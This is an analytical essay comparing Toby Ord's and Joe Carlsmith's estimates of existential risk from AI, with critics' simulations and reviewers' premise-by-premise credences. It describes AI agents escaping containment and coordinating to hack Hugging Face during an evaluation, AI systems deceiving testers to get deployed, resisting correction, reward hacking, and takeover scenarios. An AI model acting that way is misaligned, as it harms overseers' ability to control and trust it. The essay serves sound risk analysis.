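# Structured estimates of existential risk from AI: Toby Ord, Joe Carlsmith and their critics

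## What the estimates measure, and how Toby Ord reached one in ten

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People who worry about this often estimate its probability, usually without explaining how they reached their figure. The best known of the few who do explain are Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith. Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the risk at one in ten over the next hundred years in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities in a 2021 report and got about 5% by 2070.

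Figures like these are structured estimates, published probabilities given with the steps or reasons behind them. A structured estimate may be no more accurate than an offhand guess, but a reader who finds 10% absurd can look for the step that seems wrong, put in another value and see how much the answer changes.

The estimates give the probability of an existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) lists the forms it can take: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, or a dystopia from which nobody escapes. With AI, extinction may not be the main form, as Ord said in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He does not claim that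 AI would kill everyone. An AI that had taken control might keep humans around because they are interesting, and he would still count that as a catastrophe, since people would no longer decide their own future. He also dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which could come well before anybody dies.

Nobody can count past cases of humanity losing its future, so these probabilities are credences, meaning degrees of belief that a person states as numbers. To build a credence out of parts one needs conditional probabilities. P(B|A) is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true, and the chain rule combines a string of these into the probability that everything in the string happens:

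P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Suppose there is a 30% chance of heavy rain next week, a 40% chance that the river floods if it rains heavily, and a 90% chance that the bridge closes if both happen. The chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 11%. Each probability after the first must assume that the earlier events have happened. If the river floods only after heavy rain, its overall chance of flooding is 12%. Someone who used that 12% instead of the 40% would count the chance of rain twice and get about 3%.

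### Ord's table and the two factors

Ord lists his estimates in Table 6.1 of *The Precipice*. Each is his best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe from a particular source within a hundred years.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
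| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Everything together | 1 in 6 |

If the risks in the table are independent, they combine to about an 18% chance of at least one catastrophe, which is close to the table's total. AI accounts for more than half of that chance. In the caption, Ord warns that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

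Ord's one in ten estimate for AI is the product of two probabilities. The first, from his book, is a roughly one in two chance that AI agents will outperform humans at almost every task this century, which he takes to be the overall view of experts. For the second, he told Wiblin and colleagues that if people do build something more intelligent than humanity, they have an 80% chance of coming through the transition still in charge of their future, which leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe.

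P(catastrophe) = P(smarter-than-human AI) × P(catastrophe | smarter-than-human AI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Strictly speaking the sum needs another term, for catastrophes that less capable AI brings about. Ord's arithmetic sets it to zero.

Ord bases the one in two on surveys. He argues that typical AI experts and the general public both say about 50%, so anyone with a very different number has the burden of justifying it. One half is a sensible estimate, but expert opinion doesn't settle it, because the surveys' results vary with the wording of the question. In the survey he cites in the book, AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. According to a footnote, some of the researchers were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their date was 2138. Ord's century ends around 2120, so the first date implies a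 factor above one half and the second a factor below it.

Ord bases the one in five on argument, not a survey. He reasons that humans, rather than orangutans, control the planet's future because of their cognitive abilities, including the ability to communicate and work together, and that something surpassing those abilities would remove the advantage that gave humans control. The researchers trying to align AI with human values find the work extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful, so Ord has trouble seeing how anyone gets much above an 80% chance of success. He also doesn't expect obvious danger to stop the builders, because opinions about the risk will differ and the people who think it small will go ahead under economic or military pressure. He imagines software seizing power by spreading across unsecured computers and paying, threatening or enticing people to act for it, much as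 Hitler and Stalin, who each started as one man, gained most of their power through other people.

Ord rejects the view that a claim this radical should start with a tiny probability and need evidence to raise it. He sees no reason to begin nearly certain that humans will stay in control, and suggests that a reasonable starting chance of losing control is between 5% and 95%. With those two values, the formula gives a range of 2.5% to 47.5%. A reader can therefore conclude fairly quickly that the risk is not negligible, but choosing 20% is a matter of judgement. Ord acknowledges this. He doesn't think the pages he wrote on each risk should compel anyone to accept his number, and he considers someone who says 2% not all that far away, since it would take little evidence to move a person from one number to the other.

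Ord's figures also assume that people will take the risks more seriously as the technologies mature and near misses occur. Many readers take such estimates to mean the risk "if we carry on as we are". Ord's best guess for that case is about one in three for all risks together, roughly twice his total with the expected response. He didn't split the one in three by source, so there is no comparable figure for AI alone.

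### Whether to state a number at all

Ord knew that readers might mistake his guesses for measurements, but he published them because he felt it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book on these risks and describe them only in words. An author who calls a risk "serious" might mean one in a million, which is still enough to justify wearing a seat belt, or something many thousands of times larger, and readers can't tell which without a number.

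*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these estimates aren't good enough to help governments choose which speculative dangers to address. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, goes further and doubts that the numbers inform anybody. His most striking evidence is a survey of college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When the institute instead showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to fill in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

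That result should worry anyone who polls the public, but it matters less for Ord, because readers can inspect his two factors. Another of titotal's points applies more directly to him. Titotal imagines a friend who knows nothing about volcanoes and, wanting to sound humble, gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will erupt within 50 years. The scientific estimate is nearer 1 in 14,000. Ignorance alone doesn't make an event likely, and Ord's starting range of 5% to 95% looks a little like the friend's humility. But Ord also has a specific reason for thinking a loss of control plausible, the comparison with other species. Most of the disagreement is about how strong that comparison is as evidence.

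### What the one in ten covers

Aird's post, which is mostly admiring, raises two problems with the AI row. The first is that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" means. Aird lists five things it might cover:

- AI systems that aren't even trying to do what their operators want, including ones that scheme to take power
- systems that are trying, but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator
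- systems that follow the values people believe they have, where those differ from what people would value on reflection
- systems with no goals of their own that destabilise something else, such as nuclear strategy

Ord mostly discusses the first item on the list. He mentions deliberate misuse, and a gradual slide in which people hand ever more power to AI systems, as "other threats", but his table has only one row for AI. It is therefore unclear whether the one in ten covers everything on the list or only AI systems seizing control. If it covers only the latter, Ord's total for AI should be higher, because Aird suspects that at least the first four items all contribute substantially to the risk.

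In the two-factor version that Ord gave in the interview, his 20% should cover a slow slide, since that ends with humans no longer in charge. Misuse is harder to place, because a dictator with obedient AI is still a human in charge of the future, and Ord has a separate row for "other" human-made risks that includes dystopias.

Aird's second problem is with the factor of 3, which struck him as remarkably confident for this subject. The true risk can't be more than ten times Ord's figure, but it could be lower by orders of magnitude. A commenter under the post suggested that the caveat may simply restate Ord's claim to have the right order of magnitude, since rounding to the nearest power of ten can put a number off by at most a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.2. Aird allowed that Ord might mean instead that an error of a factor of 3 wouldn't surprise him at all, and that larger errors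 remain possible. Ord also describes his figure as an average over a broad range of possibilities, so someone who thought the risk was either 19% or 1%, with even odds, would report 10% too.

### Ord's view since 2020

In February 2024, Ord returned to the main risks in *The Precipice Revisited*. When he wrote *The Precipice*, the leading work towards general AI consisted of game-playing systems that learned by trial and error to beat an opponent. By 2024 language models had replaced them at the frontier, and he pointed out that these are not inherently agents. The scenario at the centre of his book, in which an AI with its own goals outmanoeuvres humanity, therefore didn't directly apply. Language models had also read something like a trillion words of human writing, much of it about how people treat each other and what others think of it. Ord therefore saw the challenge as making the systems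 care about ethics, rather than giving them enough information about it.

He weighed this against the race between companies. Microsoft had used its stake in OpenAI to challenge Google's search business, Google had merged its AI labs in response, and Ord feared that firms that understood the dangers less well would push the labs into riskier releases. Governments, however, had started to take the subject seriously. He called the overall picture for AI mixed and gave no new probabilities, saying that he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had changed enough to need a new figure.

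The first of those reassurances has since weakened considerably. Ord said in 2024 that people would probably manage to build powerful agents out of language models, and leading models now work as agents. In the November 2025 podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, he described how reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for the old game-players, had given language models goal-seeking and even deceptive behaviour. This matters for his 20% because he told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that he would worry a lot less about AI that nobody could or would turn into an agent. On the other factor, he spent part of a 2026 interview with Wiblin discussing 14 mistakes people make about when general AI will arrive. His critics still work from the 2020 table.

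### The optimizer's curse

The most drastic of those criticisms would apply to any list like Ord's, whatever the reasoning behind each estimate. In June 2026, titotal argued in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* that ranking threats inflates the estimate that comes out on top, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B has one of 1%. If a researcher estimates A at 2%, eight times too high, and B at 1.1%, A tops the list only because of the error. The noisier the estimates, the more likely it is that the top threat is the one the researcher has most exaggerated.

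To see how large the effect might be, titotal built a simulation. It gives each of 100 threats a true probability drawn from a power law, a distribution in which large values are much rarer than small ones. He set the exponent at 2 and the minimum probability at 1 in 10 million. The simulation then multiplies each true probability by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about two thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. Finally, it compares the highest estimate with that threat's true probability. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate was about 60,000-fold. In one run, the highest estimate was 6.64%, for a threat with a true probability of 0.00002%.

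The logic of the curse is sound and applies to AI's place at the top of Ord's table, but the figure of 60,000 depends on titotal's settings. Under them, the chance that a given threat's true probability exceeds x is 10⁻⁷ divided by x, or 1 in 100,000 for 1%. Even among 100 threats, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any is really that dangerous, so an estimate of 10% is almost certain to be wildly wrong before anyone has looked at the evidence for it. The median threat has a true probability of 2 in 10 million, and if a researcher studies a threat and reports 10%, Bayes' rule raises that median to only about 4 in 10 million. titotal also says that he picked the floor so that the top estimates would peak at around 5%, much like published ones. But the same published list could come from small true risks with huge errors or large true risks with modest errors, so the list alone can't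 show which is the case.

His sensitivity runs, which mostly change one setting at a time, show what matters:

- With 10 threats instead of 100, the overestimate falls to around 1,000-fold. With 1,000 threats it reaches about a million.
- A steeper power law makes little difference, and an exponent of 1.5 reduces the effect somewhat.
- Each extra order of magnitude in the standard deviation of the errors multiplies the overestimate by roughly 100.
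- If the researcher underestimates every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the top one still comes out about ten times too high.

In his runs, the curse vanished when he pushed several settings in the same direction at once. He adds that pushing one setting much further could be enough, for example if researchers underestimate the average threat by a factor of a million.

The main question is therefore how large the errors are, which leads back to Aird's complaint. In a model of this kind, as long as the floor has little effect, the typical overestimate of the top threat is a factor of about e^((α−1)σ²), where α is the exponent and σ is the standard deviation of the error in natural logarithms. If Ord's factor of 3 is treated as one standard deviation, the overestimate is a factor of a little over 3, and his 10% shrinks to about 3%. titotal assumed much larger errors, based on the spread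 of answers in expert surveys. But that spread mixes people who have thought about the question for years with people who answered in a minute, so it may be a poor measure of how far off a careful estimate is.

Commenters made related complaints. The user dan.pandori thought the choice of parameters fully explained the result, because it packed true risks too closely together and spread errors too widely. In reply, titotal ran the model with milder parameters, an exponent of 1.5 and errors of one and a half orders of magnitude, and still found a median overestimate of more than 100-fold. Jack_S objected that the model has no process of updating on evidence, and that several people had identified AI as a danger independently, often long before anyone ranked it against anything. titotal had already answered part of this in the post, where he argued that the people who study existential risk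 are a close-knit group and an early error could have spread among them. He concedes that the power law is the weakest part of his model. He borrowed it from things like earthquakes and terrorist attacks, where it describes how often events of different sizes occur within one kind of danger, not how probable extinction is across many kinds.

In another run, titotal split the threats into 50 "grounded" ones, with errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 "speculative" ones, with errors of two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually about a quarter as dangerous. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. If his AI estimate is that much noisier than his nuclear estimate, the ranking of the two risks is in doubt.

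We can use Ord's two factors to check how large a correction is plausible. If his 10% were 50,000 times too high, the true figure would be 2 in a million. Suppose his one-in-two chance of smarter-than-human AI is about right. Then the chance of catastrophe given such AI would be about 4 in a million, and anyone who accepted the full correction would have to be 99.9996% confident that humans will stay in charge of their future if they build something more intelligent than themselves. Hardly anyone would defend that figure on its own. A correction of three or ten times is much easier to believe, and it would apply almost entirely to Ord's 20% chance of catastrophe given such AI, the number he did least to break down. Carlsmith's report splits that question into smaller ones.

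## Joe Carlsmith's six premises and how they multiply to 5%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates the chance that people will permanently lose control to AI systems by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and chose 2070 because he and many of his readers should live to see whether he was right. His estimate may be narrower than Ord's estimate for AI, since it excludes people misusing obedient AI and catastrophes in which the AI doesn't seek power.

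### Why an AI might seek power

Money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any objective, so an AI that plans well has a reason to seek them, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. If its objective is faulty and people try to correct it, the AI has a reason to resist them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

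Carlsmith cites a rudimentary example of power-seeking from an OpenAI experiment, which trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them.

Many faulty objectives would never lead an AI to seek power. An AI that runs an electricity grid and cuts off one town during storms may do serious harm, but engineers can fix it. Carlsmith worries about a version that hacks into extra computers to improve its planning, or resists when engineers try to retake control of the grid. He calls this misaligned power-seeking, meaning that the AI gains or keeps power in ways its designers didn't intend, because of problems with its objectives.

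The systems he has in mind are APS systems, which have three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

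AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans its moves but models only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it produces the plan to further some objective. An APS system doesn't have to be better than humans at everything. Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar, and he warns that some systems that clear it might not be very threatening.

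### The premises and his reasons

Each credence in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true, so the last column is a running product, by the chain rule.

| Premise (by 2070) | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
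| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in misaligned ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith spent little time on the first premise. He relied partly on Open Philanthropy's research, including a model by Ajeya Cotra that starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. It put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 at more than 65%. He gave little weight to the exact numbers in expert surveys because they vary with the wording of the question, as they did in the survey Ord cited. Carlsmith could imagine a probability somewhat below 65%, but anything under 10% struck him as "weirdly confident".

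Carlsmith gives the incentives premise 80% mainly because AI that can plan would be useful. Running a company or designing an experiment means choosing actions by their likely consequences, and an AI that can't do that is of limited help. He uses "incentive" broadly, so if people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable, he counts that as an incentive to build flammable tables. The premise would therefore also hold if training general agents turned out to be the cheapest way to automate many narrower jobs, or if planning emerged in large systems without anyone intending it. The other 20% covers the possibility that collections of specialised tools do the work instead. He distrusts his own sense of which tasks need planning, because people have often been wrong when they said AI would need a particular human ability to do a task. Self-driving cars, for instance, have needed very little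 big-picture understanding.

The third premise depends heavily on what "aligned" means. Here, a fully aligned system is one that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways on any physically possible input. Carlsmith expects such a system to be very difficult to build. Developers usually train on a proxy for what they want, and optimising hard for the proxy produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what they want. One AI, rewarded for hitting targets along a boat race course, learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. Even training on a perfect measure of good behaviour can produce a system with the wrong goal, much as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use birth control.

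But premise 3 concerns practical alignment, which only requires a system to behave well on the inputs it actually receives. Carlsmith is much less sure here. Developers can restrict a system's abilities and the situations it meets, penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and researchers could have 50 years to make progress. Developers also have a commercial incentive to get it right, because customers stop buying products that do harm.

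Carlsmith's estimate is as high as 40% because a dangerous system can be extremely useful. He imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than people, that will design vaccines or win elections for anyone who rewards them properly. Some people would use them despite knowing the danger, and candidates who refused would lose to those who didn't. A system might also behave well in testing because passing the test gets it deployed. Carlsmith takes that possibility seriously but considers it fairly specific, because the system has to care about the longer term, deployment has to help it, and the developers have to miss the deception.

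The trillion dollars in premise 4 is the total damage from all such failures, in 2021 dollars. That is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and well below the $16 trillion in one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States. Carlsmith puts the probability as high as 65% because, if the earlier premises are true, people are already building tempting systems that would seek power, and he is pessimistic about getting every developer in the world to hold back. His main doubt is that smaller failures, which he calls warning shots, would probably come first, so the premise also requires people to have responded badly to them.

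Carlsmith gives premise 5 only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage is far short of disempowering nearly everyone. A frightening incident could bring recalls, new laws and international bans, and nuclear accidents helped turn countries such as the United States away from nuclear power. However, a world that has let the damage reach a trillion dollars probably hasn't solved the underlying problem, and it may not be able to if AI is improving very fast or if safe systems can't compete with unsafe ones. Carlsmith doesn't assume that a single AI takes over. Humans have power over chimpanzees without any one human ruling them, and many competing AI systems could have the same kind of power over humans.

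Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought much about premise 6. He leaves a 5% chance that it is false, to allow for AI systems making something good of the future without human control. This might happen because intelligent minds tend towards similar values, though he doubts that they would converge on values simply because those are right. He accepts that sharing power with AI might turn out to be the right choice, but wants people to make that choice deliberately.

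### How far the answer moves

Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got answers from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he was thinking about most. The range is wide because errors in the same direction compound. Six premises at 46% each multiply to about 1%, six at 61% to his 5%, and six at 86% to 40%, so a person could hold any of these views without seeming extreme about any one premise.

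He would also add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises exactly, such as an AI escaping from a laboratory before anyone decides to deploy it. In an appendix, he reworks the argument with fewer premises, partly to check for the biases that a long chain of premises can introduce.

Within a year, Carlsmith had roughly doubled his estimate. By March 2022, he put it at "something above 10%" in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, and in May he added a note to the report with the same figure. He told his audience that he had become more worried, especially about premises 2 to 5, and that using so many premises might have lowered his first estimate. He didn't name an event or finding that changed his mind, and he hadn't settled on new credences for the premises, so readers can't check the new figure step by step as they can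 the old one.

The change needn't have been large. Raising premises 2 to 5 from 80%, 40%, 65% and 40% to 90%, 50%, 75% and 50% raises the product to 10.4%. The higher values are illustrative, not Carlsmith's.

In *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2023) announced a version less than half as long as the original report, written for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. It was published as a chapter in 2025 and uses the same six premises. In the conclusion he quoted with the announcement, Carlsmith still puts the risk at "greater than 10%".

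A figure of about 14% is also attributed to Carlsmith. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute listed it in a post about the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, next to forecasts that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. According to a footnote, it is the product of the probabilities of his first four premises, the 13.5% in the table above. That is Carlsmith's probability that misaligned power-seeking causes a trillion dollars of damage. Such damage might not kill anyone, so the figure shouldn't be used as his probability of existential catastrophe.

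### The premises in December 2026

The first two premises look much stronger now than they did in 2021. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that mathematicians had failed to settle since 1946. A model that can do this outperforms the best humans at something that matters for scientific research. But this is only part of research, and Carlsmith required an APS system to automate the relevant tasks more or less completely, so a strict reader could still say that premise 1 hasn't quite come true.

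Premise 2 is harder to dispute. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. Companies want AI that can carry out a plan. Carlsmith's alternative, an economy of specialised tools that don't plan, no longer describes how the leading developers write software.

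Evidence on premise 4 took longer to appear. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking by AI systems, and one researcher she interviewed thought that the systems of the time weren't goal-directed enough to show it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

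The break-in closely matches several items on Carlsmith's 2021 list of what power-seeking might look like, including breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. It also fits his reasoning, since the agents took control of computers to get information about a score. But the damage was far less than a trillion dollars, the agents were in a test and not deployed, and nothing METR reported suggests that they wanted lasting power over anyone. The break-in shows that capable agents can seek unauthorised access together, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so on the scale that premise 4 requires.

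It is also a warning shot, as OpenAI itself called it, and premise 4 depends partly on how people respond to warning shots. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California was suing OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Carlsmith would caution against being reassured by a quiet period after such an incident. More capable systems can better predict which attempts people will catch, so warning shots may become rarer even if the problem remains.

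If a reader treats premises 1 and 2 as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other 2021 credences, the product becomes 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or 9.9%. This is an illustration, not Carlsmith's forecast. The result is close to his revised figure, but most of the increase comes from raising premise 1, which he didn't single out.

The later credences should change too. His 40% for premise 3 averaged over all the ways APS systems might arrive by 2070, many of which gave researchers decades to work on alignment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he had put a 20% chance on the systems arriving early, and thought premise 3 was 60% likely if they did and 35% likely if they didn't. That averages to 40%. Someone who then learns that they did arrive early should use the 60%, which raises the product to nearly 15%. Early arrival also leaves more years before 2070 for things to go wrong. But good evidence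 that developers catch and correct misbehaviour would lower the credences for premises 4 and 5, so the 9.9% could be too high or too low.

### Whether AI agents would seek that much power

Premises 3 and 4 depend heavily on instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that nobody has established it in the form these premises require. Thorstad, a philosopher who co-edited the book containing Carlsmith's chapter, accepts that power helps with many goals. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) state the thesis in roughly that form in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. They say that acquiring resources, improving oneself and resisting shutdown are useful for a wide variety of final goals.

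But an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world. So he thinks the argument needs a much stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue so much power that their success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

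The informal case for that claim starts from the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. Thorstad agrees that some errors will slip through, but argues that an AI can be misaligned without threatening anyone, for example if it slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. The documented errors are mostly small and often come from very simple systems, like an agent that was supposed to open chests and learned to hoard the keys. He also tested a famous example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent AI is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone alive tumours to run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

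The formal case rests on theorems, most of which build on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The basic idea is that, under most possible goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and pick from three others. If it ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a three in four chance that its favourite requires staying on. Thorstad argues that results like this don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit either. Staying on falls far short of disempowering humanity, and developers don't pick an AI's goals at random.

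Carlsmith had conceded some of this in 2021. He listed instrumental convergence among the topics where his concepts were most likely to mislead, and he allowed that training might produce agents that never consider seizing power. But his report also contains good answers to Thorstad's two main examples. People show restraint partly because most of them live among others who are about as capable as they are and who will punish them for stealing. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, and a very capable AI might find power that easy to get. GPT-4o's answer shows that it understands what people want, but Carlsmith's concern was whether AI systems will pursue it. A system that set out to deceive its testers would need to understand very well what people want. The agents that broke into Hugging Face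 could almost certainly have explained why doing so was wrong.

The best reply is that Carlsmith's premises don't require anything as strong as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Premise 4 needs only some of the deployed systems to seek power, and premise 5 is about their combined effect, so many systems that each take a modest amount could disempower humanity without any of them aiming to rule it. Carlsmith also offers probabilities, and a claim can be fairly likely even when the argument for it falls well short of establishing it. Thorstad's criticisms are still good reasons to lower the probabilities of premises 3 and 4. Halving both would cut Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1% to 1.3%.

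## What reviewers and superforecasters got from the same premises

Twelve people let Carlsmith make their reviews of his report public. Most of them gave a probability for each premise and for the whole argument, which Carlsmith had put at about 5%. Thorstad's overall figure was 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. The highest, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was above 77%.

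| Reviewer | 1. APS systems possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. $1 trillion of damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
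| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Most of the difference between Thorstad's estimate and Carlsmith's comes from premises 3 and 5. Thorstad wanted more of a positive argument that AI systems would seek power, and he doubted that they could disempower humanity permanently. The objections in his 2026 paper are a reason to be unsure about premise 3, but his probability of 0.1% means he was nearly certain that it is false.

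Thorstad comes closest to arguing for near certainty when he compares AI with himself. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he doesn't become more likely to harm her because he could commit many other crimes instead. Likewise, he thinks an AI with a reasonable capacity for moral learning won't drift towards disaster just because most possible goals lead there. That would justify a very low probability if developers could instil decent values about as reliably as parents do, but premise 3 is largely about whether they can.

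Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, was also sceptical about instrumental convergence as Carlsmith stated it. He thought developers could plausibly find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power, and he expected APS systems to arrive later. Tarsney, a philosopher, was closer to Carlsmith but somewhat more hopeful about avoiding very damaging failures. He also thought that in some of the futures where AI takes power, humans should have handed it over willingly.

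Lifland, a forecaster, was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about incentives, alignment and what would follow deployment. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he complained that the report is framed around avoiding catastrophe instead of reaching a safe state, which he thought led people to underrate the problem of having many developers. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, expected APS systems by about 2030 and had little faith in society's response. Soares regrouped the premises, so he isn't in the table. He gave APS systems an 85% chance of arriving, alignment a 95% chance of being hard, and catastrophe a 95% chance if both are true. He thought civilisation was incompetent enough to fail at alignment even if it weren't very hard.

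Much of this disagreement is about warning shots, smaller failures that could teach people how to prevent large ones. The anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, was slightly more pessimistic about alignment than Kokotajlo but gave premise 4 only 10%, expecting people to learn from such failures. Kokotajlo gave it 90% because he saw many ways suitable warnings might never occur. Soares thought that only AIs within a narrow range of ability could do enormous damage and still be corrected.

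### Kokotajlo against Garfinkel

Multiplied out, Kokotajlo's credences give 44% and Garfinkel's 0.4%, a ratio of just over 107. The six premises contribute to it very unequally:

- Alignment difficulty: 75% against 15%, a factor of 5
- Disempowerment: 95% against 30%, a factor of 3.2
- Timelines: 77% against 30%, a factor of 2.6
- Trillion-dollar damage: 90% against 50%, a factor of 1.8
- Catastrophe: 98% against 75%, a factor of 1.3
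- Incentives: 90% against 80%, a factor of 1.1

If Garfinkel adopted Kokotajlo's view of alignment and kept his own estimates for everything else, he would get only 2%. Changing his mind about one premise would hardly have brought him near Kokotajlo's answer. Neither man fully endorsed the product of his own estimates, though. In the comments under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel wrote that he would have guessed a couple of percent, and Kokotajlo's stated 65% is well above his product of 44%.

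In the same comments, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of APS systems by 2030 and Carlsmith about 20%. Kokotajlo argued that models had kept improving as developers scaled them up, and had gained new abilities such as learning a task from a few examples. Carlsmith pointed to a paper on DeepMind's language model Gopher, which found that making models larger helped less with mathematics and logical reasoning. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, so Kokotajlo has so far been closer to right on this point, although developers have changed much more than the size of their models.

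Even if we treat premises 1 and 2 as certain and keep the other credences the same, Kokotajlo's estimate would still be 37 times Garfinkel's (63% versus 1.7%).

The same exercise raises the estimate of Wallace, a philosopher of physics, from 2% to 17%, the product of his other credences once premise 1 is certain. His 2% was low mostly because he gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070, not because he was optimistic about AI. He had also suspected that people would need to understand an AI's goals to build such a system, and he doubted that developers would teach goals through anything as crude as training data. Today's developers do rely on training, so by his reasoning his 30% for premise 3 should probably rise too.

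### The Good Judgment study

The invited reviewers were mostly philosophers and people who already worked on AI risk. To get a different kind of reader, Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for reviews by superforecasters. These are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range questions.

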